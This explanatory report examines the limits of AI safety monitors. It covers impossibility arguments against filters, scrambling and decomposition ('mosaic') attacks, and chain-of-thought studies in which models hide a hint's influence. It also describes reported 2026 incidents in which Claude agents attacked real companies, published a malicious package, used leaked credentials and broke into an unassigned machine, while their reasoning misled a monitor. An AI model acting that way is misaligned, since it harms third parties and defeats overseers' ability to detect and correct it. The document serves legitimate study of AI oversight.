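1. Whether a program is permitted depends on what it does when it runs.
2. Some behaviour is permitted and some is not.
3. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, proves that no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every possible program.
4. So no filter can correctly sort every program that a model might write.

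The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically apply to real ones. It also covers every possible program, so a filter that cannot judge all of them correctly could still be right about nearly all the programs people request. Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as evidence that judging programs is difficult in practice too, especially when the people who wrote them are trying to deceive the detector.

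The next argument applies to answers of limited length, and so to real models:

1. If a text is forbidden, a reversibly scrambled copy of it is also forbidden for anyone who can unscramble it.
2. The model can scramble its answer in whatever way the user asks.
3. The filter reads only the answer and does not know which scramblings the user can undo.
4. For any permitted answer, there is some reversible rule that would turn a forbidden text into it.
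5. So the filter can never rule out that an answer is a forbidden text in disguise, and the only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing.

The second premise was doubtful in 2023 because models often made mistakes in long mechanical tasks, but models that can run code make it much more plausible. Designers can do more about the third premise, because a monitor that reads the prompt and output together, as Anthropic's 2026 classifier does, can see the request for scrambling. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not cover such monitors.

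The conclusion is also about certainty, and a monitor that estimates probabilities and accepts some mistakes doesn't have to rule out every conceivable code. For example, "Your limit is €3,000 until December 17" could be a coded message, but the bank has no reason to think so.

Finally, Glukhov and colleagues consider what happens when a user combines several permitted answers, which they call mosaic prompting:

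1. A complicated text consists of simpler pieces and a structure that joins them.
2. The pieces have ordinary uses, so a useful model must be free to produce them.
3. The user can ask for each piece in a separate conversation, and the filter judges each one alone.
4. The user knows how to join the pieces.
5. So the user can obtain a forbidden whole although the filter judged every answer correctly.

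This is the general form of a decomposition attack, and it works against both syntactic and semantic filters. The main example is ransomware, since ordinary software also needs to encrypt files. Monitors that keep a record of earlier requests weaken the third premise, but only for the traffic they have access to.

The fourth premise limits how much harm the model adds, because the more the user has to know to join the pieces, the less the model has helped. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any forbidden text from single letters, but they would already have to know the text, so the model would have contributed nothing. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and think the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

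These results rule out guaranteed detection, but monitors can still detect enough to be useful. Testers found few serious flaws in Anthropic's final classifier system, which is consistent with the theory because they tried only a tiny fraction of possible attacks. The researchers did not analyze monitors that use a model's internal activations, as Anthropic's and Google's probes now do, though they doubted that anyone could establish guarantees for those.

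A company can get stronger assurances by restricting what the model can produce or affect. The bank could let its assistant choose only from 200 approved answers, which would make it safe but not very helpful. Alternatively, its card system could reject any limit above €5,000 without an employee's approval, regardless of what the model wrote. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls like the second, borrowed from computer security, because they contain the damage even when a filter has misjudged the text.

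### Events that never reach the endpoint

Even a complete and permanent record of a conversation does not show what the user does afterwards. For example, a woman might ask a bank's assistant how to get access to her elderly mother's account, and the assistant might correctly explain powers of attorney. Three months later, she could use the account to pay her mother's care home, or she could empty it. The conversation would be the same in either case, so the bank could not tell from the record which she had done.

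When a user asks a model for a persuasive letter, the provider's record ends with the letter. It doesn't show whether the user sent it, how many people received it, or whether anybody believed it. Providers can sometimes learn the outcome from other sources, such as a police report or a victim's complaint.

Agents leave similar gaps in the trace even when they act immediately. Suppose the bank's agent writes a script to correct 900 customer records and runs it with one tool call, which returns "finished". The trace contains the script and that word, but if the script also changed 40 records it should have left alone, the evidence is in the bank's database. A monitor could predict the mistake from the script if it also knew what was in the database when the script ran.

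AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28, 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. The investigation found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The team detected the transfers through network monitoring, which records the data that actually leaves the systems.

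Companies can miss some of what their own agents do even when they monitor them. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### How much reasoning text reveals

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers often can't read it, because providers may withhold it or supply only a summary. The bank's log might show that the model used 3,000 tokens for reasoning, but not what they contained.

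Where the text is available, it may omit what influenced the answer. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions in maths, science and ethics with misleading hints added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If a model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning had left out a cause of the decision.

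The models switched to the hinted answer in roughly 20 to 27% of cases, with the larger models towards the lower end. They fairly often acknowledged a wrong answer that the researchers had placed at the start of the model's reply. They were less likely to mention outside hints, especially those that offered information they were not supposed to use. Hints of this kind changed 82% of Qwen3-14B's answers to the ethics questions.

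The researchers then had another model read the reasoning and answers and flag misbehaviour. This monitor missed few of the hint-driven answers, but it raised many false alarms. The researchers estimated the false alarm rate by multiplying the share of outputs that the monitor flagged by the share of answers that the model had kept despite the hint, which gave 54.7% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a monitor that flagged 70% of outputs from a model that kept 78% of its answers would score about the same. Because the measure multiplies two averages, it only approximates the false alarm rate.

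The monitor sometimes reached the wrong verdict even when the model's reasoning was honest. In one example, the model stated that it had used the misleading hint, and the monitor excused this as following instructions. In another, the model's final answer concealed the hint, but the monitor still caught it. Shortening the reasoning to save money made models more likely to hide a hint's influence. All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

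Anthropic found in 2026 tests on much stronger models that reasoning can also mislead a monitor. It ran one of its offline monitors over the record of one of the four intrusions, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the instructions, tool calls and results. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the attack as permitted.

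The opposite happened with the internal research model's record. The monitor would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to recognise from the rest of the transcript. A company could run its monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would cost more and produce more false alarms, but either version alone would have missed one of these two intrusions.

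### What the intrusion transcripts settled

Anthropic first described the intrusions on July 30, 2026, reporting three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. It treated them mainly as operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real companies because it took them for part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had written.

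The transcripts were long and detailed. Mythos 5 spent much of one run trying to register an account with PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. It then published a malicious package there. The package was installed by 15 outside machines, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and altered the company's users' records. When the internal research model's assigned target machine shut down on schedule, the model broke into a neighbouring one.

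| Question | What the transcripts established | What they left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What did the models do? | Their commands and the replies they received | Effects on outside systems that no reply reported |
| Did Mythos 5 think the internet was simulated? | It wrote so many times and explained away contrary evidence | Whether those statements reflected what drove its actions |
| Did Opus 4.7 think it had permission? | It called the target real and went ahead without checking | Whether it had any settled view about permission |
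| Why did the research model stop? | It stopped just after recognising a real company's name | Whether it would usually have stopped there |

Anthropic had to experiment on the models to investigate the items in the right-hand column. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the long run had biased its interpretation.

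Anthropic also restarted the model from a point just before it committed to publishing the package, adding more signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. This suggests that belief in a simulation was not the whole explanation, since weakening that belief should then have changed the behaviour more.

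Opus 4.7's answers depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it said every time that its actions were not allowed. Anthropic also replayed the moment at which the research model had stopped, allowing it up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision may have been luck.

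Researchers also examined Mythos 5's internal activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text referred to a simulation, one tool detected signs that the model represented the environment as real. The tool sometimes produces made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

The transcripts were therefore good evidence of what the model did but poor evidence of why. Most investigators would be less able than Anthropic to investigate further, because these experiments require access to the model, and the activation tests require its weights. A bank or court that has only the stored text can read the reasons the model gave but can't test whether changing those reasons would have changed its actions.

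### What an absence of flags proves

If a monitor does not flag an account, that is some evidence that the account is harmless. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the monitor's recall, the share of malicious accounts it flags. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, 1% of them malicious, and a monitor with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor would miss 50 of the 100 malicious accounts, so about 0.5% of unflagged accounts would be malicious, compared with 1% of all accounts.

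| | Malicious accounts | Harmless accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,801 |

An unflagged account is malicious with probability 50 / (50 + 9,801), or about 0.5%. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

P(malicious | no flag) = (1 − r)b / ((1 − r)b + (1 − f)(1 − b))

The absence of alerts halves the probability that a customer is malicious, from 1% to 0.5%. This is reassuring about any one customer, who was very probably innocent to begin with, but much less so about the service as a whole, because half the malicious accounts are still open.

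A real provider wouldn't know the 50% or the 1%, only that its reviewers had confirmed 50 malicious accounts among the flags. A monitor with 10% recall could also catch 50 if there were 500 malicious accounts. An unflagged account would then have a 4.6% chance of being malicious, nine times the chance in the example above. Test cases may not reveal the monitor's true recall, since Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate safety.

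Further months without a flag may add little evidence that an account is benign. If the monitor had an independent 50% chance each month of catching each malicious account, six months without a flag would lower the probability that an account is malicious from 1% to about 0.02%. But if its recall is 50% because it always catches one kind of misuse and never catches another, the malicious accounts left after the first month are the ones it can't detect, and the probability is still about 0.5% after six months. The provider's recall is zero for anything a customer does on a private model, so the absence of flags is no evidence about that use.

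Anthropic's July search for further intrusions relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including one in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems. Anthropic found that intrusion in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

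Finding all four known incidents is only limited evidence that the search would find others. A search with an independent 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of such incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four before it ran the search, which probably made them easier to find than an incident it didn't know about.
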